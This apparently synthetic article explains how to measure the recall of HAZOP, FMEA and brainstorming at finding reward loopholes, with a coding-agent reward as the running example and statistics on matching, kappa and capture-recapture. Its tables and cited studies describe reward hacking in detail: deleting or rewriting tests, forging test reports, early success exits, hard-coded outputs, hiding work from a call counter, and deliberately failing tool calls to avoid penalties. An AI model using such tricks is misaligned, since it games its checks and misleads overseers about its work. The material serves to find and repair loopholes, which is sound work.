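# Measuring how many reward specification failures a structured enumeration method finds

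## Reward loopholes and the methods that list them

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number called the reward, and the training procedure changes the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more frequent. The scoring rule, or *reward specification*, may be a formula, a suite of software tests, a written rubric or a second AI model that acts as a judge. It seldom covers everything its designer had in mind. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot. Its designer wants everything in its proper place, but the reward measures visible clutter, so the robot can score well by hiding things in the wrong cabinets and under tables.

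Specification gaming, or reward hacking, is behavior that satisfies the literal reward specification without achieving what the designer intended. DeepMind (2020) compared it to a student who copies homework to get the right answers instead of learning the material, and had by then collected around 60 examples. To find such loopholes before training, analysts can use the kind of written procedures that engineers in the chemical, aerospace and car industries have long used to list the ways a design could fail. In a *structured enumeration method* like these, the analyst divides the specification into parts and asks a fixed set of questions about each one. It is difficult to know what share of the real failures the resulting list contains.

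### The reward of a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a software project, for example to fix a reported bug. Each of these actions is a tool call. The project comes with tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should, and in this example the agent can see them. The designer chooses the following reward:

R = 1 (if all visible tests pass) − 0.01 × (number of tool calls)

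An agent that passes the tests earns 0.95 if it uses 5 calls and 0.70 if it uses 30. An agent that fails after 30 calls earns −0.30, and one that stops immediately earns 0.

Rewards of this type are common. In the usual construction, described in *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), the agent receives a real project as it stood before a bug fix, and the reward comes from tests that fail without the fix and pass with it. Those tests are normally hidden from the agent, so the example here is a weaker design than most. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, describes a reward of 1.0 when the project's own tests pass, plus small penalties for faulty tool calls. *One Policy Is Enough* (2026) shows what can happen when a reward has no penalty per call. A model with such a reward made 18.33 calls per question, while the reference solutions averaged 3.15. About half of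 its calls were repeats, and in 97% of episodes it reached its call limit without giving an answer.

Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at one bug. Seven are honest, use 20 calls each and fail, so each earns −0.20. In the eighth, the agent rewrites a test so that it passes, and earns 0.96 after 4 calls. Many training algorithms compare each attempt with the average of the other attempts at the same task (the Laguna models use a version that weights attempts by length). The eighth attempt scores 1.16 above the average of the other seven, so the update makes its steps more probable. Each honest attempt scores about 0.17 below its comparison average, so its steps become less probable. This calculation does not take into account how the agent got the tests to pass. Gui notes that training reinforces behaviour that violates the intent of the reward just as it would reinforce a real solution.

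A *loophole* is a way to earn reward by behaviour that the designer did not want, whether or not any system uses it. An *exploit* is the use of a loophole by an attacker or by a system in training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied a judge model for mathematics that accepts a lone opening brace, "{", as a correct answer on 63% of problems. They trained a small language model with this judge as the only source of reward. The model produced the brace, or any of 13 other known kinds of trick, only five times in 76,800 answers, and no exploit took hold. Training can reinforce a trick only if the model tries it and the judge rewards it. When the researchers first taught the model the tricks and then trained it on hard problems, it exploited the same judge in all three runs. The brace was a loophole in both experiments, so an analyst who had listed it beforehand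 would have been right even when no exploit took hold.

### HAZOP applied to both terms

The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, dates from the 1970s and is used mainly in chemical plants. According to the process-safety firm Primatech, a team of three to eight people divides the plant into nodes, such as a vessel or a section of pipe, and states the design intent of each node, or what the designers want to happen there. The team then combines guide words with parameters such as flow or pressure. NO plus flow gives "no flow", and the team looks for the causes of that deviation, its consequences and the safeguards already in place. Some pairings need interpretation. For AS WELL AS flow, the team asks what else can happen while the liquid flows, and one answer is a chemical reaction that blocks the pipe. NO temperature has no meaning, so the team drops it.

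Each term of the coding agent's reward can serve as a node. The test term is meant to reward tests that run as written and pass because the agent has fixed the bug. The call cost is meant to get the agent to make the calls the job needs and no others.

| Guide word and meaning | Test term (+1) | Call cost (−0.01 per call) |
|---|---|---|
| NO: the intent fails completely | No test does its check, because the agent makes the test program exit early with a success code. | The agent makes no calls and stops, for a certain reward of 0. |
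| MORE: too much of a quantity | The agent raises the time limit, so a program that is far too slow passes. | The agent packs more work into each call, for example one long script for 0.01. |
| LESS: too little of a quantity | Fewer tests run, because the agent deletes the failing ones. | The agent skips calls that the job needs, such as reading the surrounding code. |
| AS WELL AS: the intent plus something else | The tests pass, but the change also breaks a feature that no visible test covers. | While inspecting the project, the agent also reads the finished fix in its stored history. |
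| PART OF: only some of the intent | The new code works only for the inputs that appear in the tests. | The counter leaves out calls that end in an error, so the agent makes its commands end in one. |
| REVERSE: the opposite of the intent | The agent rewrites a test so that it demands the faulty behaviour. | A call would have to raise the score, which is impossible unless the agent can write to the counter. |
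| OTHER THAN: something different instead | The agent alters the test report, and the scorer reads "passed". | The work runs through something that does not count as a call, such as a second agent started from the command line. |

Each entry is only a *finding* until someone checks it against the training code. For instance, if the counter registers every call, the PART OF entry for the call cost is a false alarm.

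Published lists and audits already contain many of the entries for the test term. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) lists the early exit, the altered test report, and objects that compare as equal to anything. The catalogue in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) includes deleted tests and extended time limits. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) records an example for PART OF, in which a change to the web framework Django hard-codes the database alias "other" because the test uses that alias.

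The guide words help an analyst more with the penalty per call, which looks harmless. If an agent has a 20% chance of fixing a hard bug after 30 calls, the expected reward of trying is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, while giving up immediately earns 0. On such tasks the reward favours an agent that does nothing. *SlimSearcher* (2026) warns that a fixed penalty per tool call biases an agent towards brevity. The Laguna developers instead deduct 0.1 if their agent exits before a minimum number of calls, a rule they tuned against attempts that "give up" before verifying the solution. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports a similar problem at Cursor, a code editor company. Their coding model learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it incurred no penalty for code it did not write.

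Primatech holds that some combination of guide word and parameter will generate any conceivable deviation, but that a team will miss scenarios if it does not fully define the design intent. The AS WELL AS entry about the stored history depends on that definition. Neither term of the formula specifies where the fix comes from, so an analyst finds this loophole only by including "the agent writes the fix itself" in the intent. The loophole is more a flaw in the training environment than in the formula. Dharna and colleagues separate these two kinds of flaw in their collection but acknowledge that their categories overlap. HAZOP teams in chemical plants add "global" nodes for events that affect the whole process, and a reward analyst would need one for the environment.

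The table would have entirely missed another exploit at Cursor, which came from how the developers handled the data and not from any term of the reward. They discarded training examples with invalid tool calls, and the model learned to make an invalid call on tasks it would probably fail, which let it avoid the negative reward.

Practitioners acknowledge this dependence on the analyst. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, surveyed ten offshore operators and described HAZOP as only potentially complete, because its completeness depends critically on how skilfully the leader and the team interpret the guide words. Some guide words are catch-alls (OTHER THAN is surely one) and some are ambiguous. *Hazard analysis of human--robot interactions with HAZOP--UML* (2016) adds that there is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field.

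Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, called the existing HAZOP guide words unproven for machine learning and redefined several of them for a study of an underwater vehicle. *RL-STPA* (2026) adapts a different hazard analysis method to reinforcement learning, but it starts from a trained agent and searches for failures by experiment, without examining the reward.

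### One FMEA row, and no method at all

Failure mode and effects analysis, or FMEA, starts with the steps of a process instead of deviations in its parameters. In the version described in the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *QI Essentials Toolkit* (2017), a team lists the steps and notes what could go wrong at each, why, and with what effect. The team then scores from 1 to 10 how likely the failure is to occur, to escape detection and to cause severe harm. Multiplying the three scores gives the risk profile number, which ranges from 1 to 1,000. In one of the toolkit's examples, patients receive a drug after the doctor has stopped it, because a day's supply is still in the drawer. The scores are 10, 5 and 5, which give a risk profile number of 250. A row for the coding agent could look like this, with invented scores.

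| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | Run the visible tests on the agent's final version of the project |
| Failure mode | All tests pass although the bug is still there |
| Cause | The agent can edit the test files |
| Effect | Training makes test editing more frequent |
| Likelihood of occurrence | 6 |
| Likelihood of escaping detection | 4 |
| Severity | 8 |
| Risk profile number | 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 |
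| Action | Restore the original test files before scoring |

If the action lowers the likelihood of occurrence to 1, the number falls to 32. Such scores help a team decide what to repair first, but they rank only the failures already on the list, so the team can't use them to tell whether any are missing.

The row also groups loopholes differently from the HAZOP table. That table has separate entries for early exits, deleted tests, special-cased inputs, reversed tests and altered reports, but all five could be listed as causes of this one failure mode. Whether an analyst has found one loophole or five depends on the matching rule, which has to be fixed before counting.

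In free brainstorming, analysts read the reward and write down whatever occurs to them. They would probably begin with well-known hacks, and Gui gives a typical short list: changing or deleting tests, special-casing the test inputs, and exiting early with a success status. All of these concern the test term. The analysts would have no prompt to consider the call cost, and their notes would not show whether they had considered it and found nothing or had never looked. A HAZOP record can show this if the team makes an entry for every guide word. Some of the companies that Rushton and colleagues surveyed did so, while others recorded only the items that called for action. HAZOP teams also brainstorm, using the guide words only to decide where to do so next.

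### Why every evaluation needs a substitute for the full list

An analyst's *recall* is the share of all the loopholes in a reward that the analyst has found. Measuring it requires knowing how many loopholes there are, and nobody knows that even for a reward as short as the one above. Deshpande and colleagues call their catalogue of 54 kinds of coding hack "exhaustive", but the broken tool calls at Cursor have no obvious place in it. The catalogue is also too broad for the coding agent here, because it includes padding the code with comments, which would earn this agent no reward. *FrogNano* (2026), a paper on another coding agent, uses a different classification. It counts a fix that works only for a narrow special case as a hack, but a self-written test that cannot fail is only noted in the report and never decides the verdict by itself.

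More cataloguing would help, but it may never be complete. Of the 26 surprises that Dharna and colleagues collected, 16 had no earlier written account and came directly from the scientists involved, so individual researchers knew of many cases that were missing from the published record. Systems also keep looking for loopholes after a designer has closed the obvious ones. Gui removed every later version of the code from the test projects and cut off the network, but nearly every model in the study still searched for the answer, some across the whole file system.

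Evaluators therefore score findings against a *reference set*, a list of loopholes that stands in for the complete one. They can plant loopholes, as *SimHack* (2026) does with a reward that gives full reward for passing either the real tests or a weaker check. This gives an exact count, but only of the loopholes somebody thought to plant. They can pool the findings of several analysts, such as the two hospital teams that each carried out an FMEA on the same two antibiotics in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012), but the pool lacks anything all the analysts missed. They can use accident records, as Shebl and colleagues also did with the hospital's incident reports, but these cover only incidents that have already happened and that staff chose to report. Or they can train a system and record what it exploits, as Lyu and colleagues did in 36 main runs,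 of which 12 produced an exploit and 24 used none of the loopholes in the judge.

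## What counts as one distinct loophole

The five HAZOP entries that fit into a single FMEA row can count as five loopholes or as one. An analyst's recall therefore depends on the *matching rule*, the criterion for when two findings describe the same loophole. The rule must specify a unit, the feature that both findings must share.

### One reward, three recall figures

Suppose the reference set for the coding agent's reward contains the eight behaviours below. They work by four mechanisms, and three repairs would remove them all.

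| | Behaviour of the agent | Mechanism | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deletes failing tests | Changes the tests | Score the code in a clean copy of the project, with the original tests and settings and a fresh report |
| 2 | Rewrites a test to demand the faulty behaviour | Changes the tests | Clean copy |
| 3 | Raises the time limit in the test settings | Changes the tests | Clean copy |
| 4 | Alters the saved test report | Forges the result | Clean copy |
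| 5 | Hard-codes the outputs that the tests expect | Recognises the tests | Add hidden tests with other inputs and names |
| 6 | Writes code that checks which test is calling it | Recognises the tests | Hidden tests |
| 7 | Packs its work into one long script | Works out of the counter's sight | Charge for every command, not every tool call |
| 8 | Starts a second agent from the command line | Works out of the counter's sight | Charge per command |

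Analyst A finds behaviours 1, 2, 5 and 7, which is four of the eight, or 50%. These cover every mechanism except the forged result, so A scores 75% by mechanism. A designer who acted on A's list would make all three repairs, so A scores 100% by repair.

Analyst B finds behaviours 1 to 5 and scores 63% by behaviour, 75% by mechanism and 67% by repair. B's score is higher than A's by behaviour, the same by mechanism and lower by repair. If A had used HAZOP and B had brainstormed, which method scored higher would have depended on the unit chosen.

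These scores give an analyst credit for a whole group after finding one member. If the evaluator instead required every member, A's score by mechanism would fall from 75% to 0% and B's to 50%.

### What each unit suits

CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates reports of software vulnerabilities, treats what counts as one vulnerability as a choice that depends on the purpose of the database. What counts as one loophole is likewise a choice that depends on why loopholes are being counted.

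Behaviour is the natural unit for predictions about training, because training reinforces particular behaviours and training logs record them. Counts of behaviours are also the easiest to inflate, since an analyst can list deleting one test and deleting a whole test file as two findings. Mechanisms suit comparisons across rewards, because the same mechanism, such as forging a result, can work under many different scoring rules, but analysts can describe a mechanism at almost any level of generality.

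Counting loopholes by their place in the specification shows which parts of the reward a method did not cover. By this unit, A scores 100% and B scores 50%, because B did not cover the call cost. The measure is crude, though, because there are only two terms to find. Counting by harm suits risk rankings and comparisons with accident records, which often describe what went wrong better than why. But behaviours 1 to 6 all do the same harm, because the agent earns reward while the bug remains, so a single finding would cover most of the reference set.

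Counting loopholes by repair suits the designer, who has to decide what to change. It is also practical, because evaluators can test by experiment whether one repair stops two behaviours.

### Counting by repair in software security

Researchers who study fuzzing have tested ways to count distinct bugs. A fuzzer runs a program on many altered inputs and saves those that crash it. Thousands of saved inputs may trigger the same bug, so researchers merge them with automatic rules. Klees and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, checked two such rules on cxxfilt, a small programming utility. They built 812 successive versions of it and ran 57,142 crashing inputs on every one. When an input stopped crashing the program after a particular change, they assigned it to the bug that change had fixed. They also read each of these changes to see whether it fixed several bugs at once, and counted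 one of them as five fixes, which gave a total of nine bugs.

One of the rules treats a crash as new if it takes a sufficiently different path through the code. It counted 57,044 "unique" crashes, more than 6,300 for every real bug. The other rule compares the last three function calls recorded before the crash, and it counted 595, or 66 per bug. It also grouped different bugs together. About 16% of its labels covered more than one bug, and one bug had no label of its own, so a researcher who relied on the labels would have missed it.

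The unit also affected the comparison of methods. The fuzzer AFLFast produced significantly more unique crashes than its predecessor AFL (p = 10⁻¹⁰), but the difference in actual bugs was not significant (p = 0.066). Later work still relies on such rules. *Revisiting Neural Program Smoothing for Fuzzing* (2023) groups crashes by their function calls and reports 264 bugs in one program for one fuzzer and 8 for another. Without the repairs, it is hard to know how much of that gap is real. A human analyst's list is far too short for overcounts on this scale, but evaluators can still make both kinds of error when they count its entries.

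The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, which assigns identifiers to publicly known software vulnerabilities, used to count them by type of flaw and now counts them by repair. Under the older rule, five flaws of the same type in the same version of a product shared one identifier if one person published them within a day. HSSEDI's *Suggestions for Simplifying the Common Vulnerability and Exposures (CVE) Counting Method* (2016), written for the US Department of Homeland Security, objected that the security community had not agreed whether to define a type by its cause, its impact or the method of attack. It proposed counting flaws that developers can fix independently, and predicted that this would cut processing time by about 10%.

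The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) now use this unit. If the organisation that assigns identifiers is unsure whether two issues can be fixed independently, it should give them only one identifier. It should also treat two conditions as one vulnerability if the second arises only when the first does. In the Linux kernel, identifiers match repairs almost one to one. *Security Fix Dynamics* (2026) counts 19,202 CVE records and 18,726 distinct changes that fix them.

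Even so, totals differ between databases. *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (Jericho, 2026) compares the 48,175 CVE identifiers published in 2025 with the 44,146 vulnerabilities that VulnDB, a commercial database, recorded for that year. Jericho concludes that at least 4,000 of the identifiers do not represent distinct vulnerabilities. The text was a draft for a report by VulnDB's owner, and part of the gap exists because some identifiers belong to older disclosures. But Jericho also describes researchers who "farm" identifiers by requesting several for the same flaw. Analysts who get credit for each finding would have a similar incentive to split their entries.

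A looser definition of a valid entry can also raise a total. Melotti (2025), in *Linux CVE workgroup*, reports that about 20 kernel CVE identifiers were assigned a month before February 2024, when the kernel project began assigning its own, and about 60 a week afterwards. Weiner (2026), in *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades*, notes that the definition of a kernel CVE has expanded beyond security. A matching rule cannot correct for this, so evaluators should decide which findings are valid before merging any.

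### When people match two lists

Most findings on an analyst's list are sentences, so a person has to judge whether two of them mean the same thing, whereas a computer can rerun a crash. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, studied two contractors competing to supply the same equipment to the UK Ministry of Defence. Independent safety auditors compared the contractors' hazard lists, and their comparisons fell into four classes.

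| Class | Example from the hazard lists | Equivalent for the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Same wording | Inadvertent operation of a function / the same function "inadvertently activated" | "Agent deletes failing tests" / "Deletion of failing tests by the agent" |
| 2. Same meaning | "Exposure to excessive noise" / "High audible noise level" | "Agent deletes failing tests" / "Only the passing tests remain" |
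| 3. One-to-many | Stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications / "Human error" | Deleted tests, rewritten tests and a raised time limit / "Agent tampers with the tests" |
| 4. Unmatched | "Exposure to excessive vibration" / no entry | Second agent started from the command line / no entry |

The auditors needed very little time for the first two classes, although even the noise example is not quite clean. A high noise level could also reveal soldiers' position to an enemy, which the other contractor's wording does not cover. One-to-many matches gave the most difficulty, because there are several defensible ways to count them. Take the coding-agent example in the table, with three specific findings on one list and one broad finding on the other:

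- If the matcher merges all four findings, there is one loophole and both analysts found it.
- If the matcher splits the broad finding into three, there are three loopholes and both analysts found them all.
- If the broad finding earns credit for only one of the three, the analysts share a third of the loopholes.
- If the matcher considers the broad finding a separate loophole, there are four and the analysts share none.

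The overlap can therefore be anything from 0% to 100% even though neither analyst's list changes. This affects any estimate of what both analysts missed. Caseley and colleagues based their estimate on the 35 hazards shared by the two final lists, and noted that it relies on one-to-many problems being minimal. Generous matching also gives vague entries too much credit. The entry "the agent earns the reward without fixing the bug" would match six of the eight behaviours in the reference set, although the designer would learn almost nothing from it.

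Usability researchers met the same problem when they compared lists of the difficulties people have with software. *Comparison of evaluation methods using structured usability problem reports* (Lavery, Cockton and Atkinson, 1997) examined studies that had matched predicted problems with those found in user tests, as an evaluator might match predicted loopholes with the exploits seen in training. It found that the matching procedures lacked rigour or generality, and proposed a fixed structure for reporting each problem.

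Hornbæk and Frøkjær (*Comparison of techniques for matching of usability problem descriptions*, 2008) had 52 novices match the same set of usability problem descriptions, each using one of four techniques. One technique grouped problems with similar solutions, and another used the structure from Lavery and colleagues. Both the number of groups and the problems placed together differed between techniques.

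In a separate study, Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novices test software and then match the resulting problems alone and in teams, while ten experts matched the same problems independently. Agreement between evaluators was about 40%. The amount of disagreement was similar for individuals, teams and experts, but the three groups fundamentally disagreed about which problems were similar. The researchers suggest not assuming that a correct matching exists. That seems too pessimistic when an evaluator can repair a loophole and see what stops working, but it is a fair warning about untested lists.

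The same people may also merge problems differently in pairs than alone. In *Novice Evaluators' Behavior when Consolidating Usability Problems Individually or Collaboratively*, Hvannberg and Law had eight novices extract 71 problems and remove duplicates, first alone and then in pairs. By the study's statistical model, the novices kept about five problems separate for every one they merged when alone, but merged about three for every one they kept separate when in pairs. Some of this change is expected because each pair started with two lists made from the same recordings and so had more duplicates to remove. The novices were significantly more confident in pairs, but the study had no correct answer to check whether that confidence was justified.

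Coarse units are easier to agree on. MeasuringU's *Frameworks for Classifying UI Problems* describes a test in which ten experts sorted 15 usability problems using a decision tree with up to six levels. Their agreement, measured by kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance), was 0.978 at the top level, 0.719 at the fifth and 0.299 at the sixth. Evaluators who count fine-grained behaviours should therefore expect more disputes than those who count places in the specification.

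### How audits of AI scoring count

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automated auditor, BenchJack, and ran it on ten benchmarks for AI agents. Benchmarks, like many training rewards, score agents with test suites, scripts and judge models. The audit found 219 "distinct" flaws in eight classes and produced a working exploit for each benchmark, so its result could be reported as 219, 8 or 10, depending on whether one counts flaws, classes or exploited benchmarks.

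Most of the flaws affect either a single task or every task in a benchmark. The total of 219 counts each flaw once, so a small gap in one task has the same weight as the central flaw in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks. That flaw lets a nine-line file make nearly every task count as solved. If the score is calculated by class instead, a method that finds one flaw in each of the eight classes scores 100% while missing the other 211 flaws.

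BenchJack also exposed a problem with counting by repair, which is that the count depends on how thorough each repair is. After one round of patches, nearly all the original exploits stopped working. But when the auditor attacked again, the share of hackable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. Some patches had blocked one route but left the agent and the evaluator in the same environment, where other routes remained open. Similarly, if the coding agent's designer restored the test files but still trusted the saved report, behaviour 4 would need a fourth repair, and analyst A would score 75% by repair instead of 100%.

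Other audits count hackable tasks. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, a task is hackable if its tests accept a patch that behaves differently from the reference solution. One attacker model produced 18 such patches across 11 of 49 tasks, so 11 tasks counted as hackable. A stronger model found 28 or 29 hackable tasks in each run. The same paper mentions an audit by another group that found 323 hackable tasks among 1,968.

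Counting hackable tasks helps a developer decide which tasks to repair or leave out of training. It is much less useful for measuring an analyst's recall, because a task with five loopholes counts the same as a task with one, and a single loophole in shared scoring code can make every task hackable.

### A matching procedure to fix in advance

Matching requires judgement, but an evaluator can keep that judgement from favouring one method. The following procedure draws on the practices above, and the evaluator can decide every step before anyone sees the findings.

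1. The evaluators write down the matching rule and a list of possible repairs. Each repair is a single change that the designer could make on its own and that leaves the reward for the reference solution intact. Two findings match if the same repair removes both. In doubtful cases the evaluators merge them, as the CVE Program recommends.
2. Analysts report every finding in the same form: what the agent does, which term pays for it, why the designer would object, and what would stop it. A broad finding earns credit only for behaviours that it describes concretely enough for someone to try.
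3. Someone outside the matching removes the analysts' names and any guide words, which would give away the method, and shuffles the findings. Two matchers then work separately before they settle their differences, and the evaluators publish how often they disagreed. Caseley and colleagues took a similar precaution when they withheld the first auditor's results from the second.
4. Where possible, the evaluators script each behaviour and run it against each repaired version of the reward. For the example above this takes 24 runs, and the results replace the matchers' opinions wherever the two conflict.
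5. The evaluators report recall by behaviour and by repair, and publish the groupings so that others can recount. Salgado did something similar in a thesis on usability inspection, which scored the same reports under a relaxed and a strict criterion. If one method leads by behaviour and the other by repair, as with analysts A and B, the evaluators report both results and do not name an overall winner.

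## The formulas for recall, agreement and what remains unfound

Most of the measures below are ratios of counts made after evaluators have checked and matched the findings. In an invented example, an evaluator plants 12 loopholes in a reward, and two new analysts, again called A and B, examine it separately.

| | A | B | Both | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted loopholes | 8 | 7 | 5 | 10 |
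| Real loopholes that nobody planted | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| False alarms | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| All findings | 15 | 12 | 6 | 21 |

The evaluator now knows of 16 real loopholes, the 12 planted ones and 4 others. Between them, the analysts found 14.

### Recall and precision

If the 12 planted loopholes are the reference set, recall (the share of the set that an analyst found) is 8/12, or 0.67, for A and 7/12, or 0.58, for B. Precision (the share of an analyst's findings that are real loopholes) is 11/15, or 0.73, for A and 9/12, or 0.75, for B.

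The unplanted loopholes count towards precision but not towards recall. If the evaluator treated everything outside the planted set as an error, A's precision would fall to 8/15, or 0.53, and A would lose credit for finding three loopholes that the evaluator had missed. Someone therefore has to check each unplanted finding against the reward.

An analyst can have perfect precision and still miss most failures. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) tested language models on code files with a known number of security flaws. In C files with nine flaws each, the model qwen2.5-32B raised no false alarms but found only 15% of the flaws.

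### Overlap and kappa

The overlap of two lists is the number of shared findings divided by the number of distinct findings on either list. A and B share 6 of 14 real loopholes, an overlap of 0.43. Including false alarms would lower the overlap to 6/21, or 0.29, so the evaluator has to state which findings were counted.

Statisticians call this ratio the Jaccard coefficient. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the rule of thumb that at 0.5 or below, once either rater has flagged an item, the other agrees no more often than a coin toss would. A related measure, positive agreement, divides twice the number of shared findings by the combined length of the lists, which gives 12/20, or 0.60, for A and B. Neither measures recall, since two careless analysts who both list only the same three obvious loopholes would score 1 on both.

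Kappa corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which two raters agree, and Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. In an example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two obstetricians label 20 fetal heart-rate traces. They agree that 6 are abnormal and 11 are normal, so Pₒ is 17/20, or 0.85. One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%. Random labels at those rates would agree on 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52 of the traces, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

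Calculating kappa requires the 11 traces that both doctors called normal. Open-ended enumeration has no equivalent count, because nobody knows how many possible loopholes both analysts rejected or never thought of. If the evaluator assumes 16 candidate loopholes, kappa for A and B is −0.05. With 100 candidates it is 0.56, and with 1,000 it is 0.60, although neither analyst's list has changed. Kappa converges on positive agreement as the number of possible items grows (see the glossary entry *f measure*), so for very long candidate lists it adds nothing to positive agreement.

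Kappa is better suited to labelling a fixed list. For example, two checkers could mark each of the 21 findings as real or false, or two analysts could mark whether each of the 14 cells in the coding agent's HAZOP table contains a loophole.

Even with a fixed list, kappa becomes unstable when positives are rare. Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, had three people label 200 runs of coding agents and compared the majority verdicts with those of AI judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the human verdict in 98.0% of runs on whether the agent had made unnecessary changes to its working environment, but kappa was −0.01. These figures would arise if the people flagged two runs and the judge flagged two different ones, because two raters who each say "no" 99% of the time agree on 98.02% of runs by chance. If one of the judge's two flags had matched one of theirs, kappa would have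 been 0.49.

Do and colleagues attribute such scores largely to the rarity of violations. Rarity explains why kappa is so sensitive, but the judge also performed poorly. With only four disagreements in 200 runs, kappa can be negative only if the judge missed every violation that the people saw. Evaluators should therefore publish the counts behind a kappa, or at least the positive agreement, which is zero here.

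### Suokas's three ratios

Caseley and colleagues describe three measures that the safety researcher Suokas proposed for hazard analysis. Each divides a count of hazards found by a different total.

| Ratio | Hazards counted | Divided by | What the denominator leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Those found by one analyst or team | All hazards found in the experiment | Anything that every participant missed |
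| Coverage | Those found by the method | All hazards found in the experiment that the method is designed to look for | Anything outside the method's search pattern, as well as anything every participant missed |
| Validity | Those in accident reports that the method also found | All hazards in the accident reports | Hazards that have not yet caused an accident, or whose accidents nobody reported |

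A's reliability is 11/14, or 0.79, and B's is 9/14, or 0.64. The scores would be 0.69 and 0.56 against the 16 loopholes the evaluator knows about. Reliability also depends on who else took part, so an analyst working alone would always score 100%. A similar problem affects *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), which compares language models with the security company Snyk's own code scanner. The scanner scores 100% for every type of vulnerability because its findings define the reference set.

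Missing Cursor's problem with discarded training examples would not lower the coverage of a HAZOP of the reward formula, because the formula contains no term for those examples. This is reasonable when measuring whether analysts apply a method properly, but a designer who wants to know what failures remain in the reward needs validity, which has a wider denominator. The choice can matter in practice, since Suokas measured 89% coverage but only 71% validity for HAZOP.

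### Estimating the total from two lists

None of these ratios measures how many loopholes nobody knows about. Capture-recapture estimates that number from the overlap between lists. Ecologists use it to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and later check what share of a second catch is marked. Here, the loopholes on A's list are the marked animals, and B's list is the second catch.

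Let n₁ be the number of real loopholes that A found, n₂ the number that B found, and m the number that both found. A found 6 of B's 9 loopholes, or two thirds. If A is just as likely to find a loophole that B found as any other, A should also have found about two thirds of all N loopholes. This means that m/n₂ = n₁/N, which rearranges to

N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 11 × 9 / 6 = 16.5

*Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) derives the same formula from a table with one unknown cell. The two analysts found 6 of the same loopholes, only A found 5 others, only B found 3 others, and both missed x. If the two searches are independent, 6 × x = 5 × 3, so x is 2.5. Adding the 14 loopholes found gives an estimated total of 16.5 again.

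Caseley and colleagues measure an analyst's efficiency as m/n₂. This ratio estimates recall without planted loopholes, and is 6/9 (0.67) for A and 6/11 (0.55) for B.

The basic formula is biased for small samples and fails when the lists share nothing, since it then divides by zero. Chapman's correction is

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1 = 12 × 10 / 7 − 1 = 16.1

El Emam and Laitenberger simulated two-person inspections under 48 sets of conditions and compared six estimators. Chapman's estimator was the best for deciding whether a document needed another inspection, but it returns a number even when the data contain almost no information. *Context Engineering* (2026) applies it to two reviews that found 0 and 12 defects. The estimated total is 12, which implies that no defects remain, even though the review that found none provides no evidence that the other was complete.

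An estimate from two short lists is also imprecise. The usual variance formula for Chapman's estimate is

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / ((m + 1)²(m + 2))

For A and B, the estimated variance is 4.6, which gives a standard error of 2.1 and an approximate 95% interval from 12 to 20. The lower end is impossible because the analysts have already found 14 failures.

The interval assumes that every match is correct. If the matchers had merged one more pair of findings, m would be 7 and the basic estimate would fall to 14.1; with one pair fewer, it would rise to 19.8. False alarms distort the estimate more. Leaving in all the raw findings gives 15 × 12 / 6 = 30, nearly twice the basic estimate. Ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples have the same problem, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes. A genotyping error creates a "ghost"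 animal that nobody catches again, so it lengthens one list without adding to the overlap.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured the effect of poor matching in a setting where the true total was known. Three incomplete logs recorded an AI agent's actions, and a separate program counted every action. When the records carried exact identifiers, the estimator's 95% interval contained the true total about 95% of the time in both test environments. When Theodoro instead matched records by what the action did, that rate fell to 89% in one environment and 40% in the other. Most matches between analysts' findings are similarly inexact.

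### The error-seeding estimate

Planting loopholes is another way to estimate the total number. Briand, El Emam and colleagues, in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*, credit the idea to Mills, who proposed adding artificial defects to software before testing it. In capture-recapture terms, the planted defects are the marked animals, and the testers' findings are the second catch.

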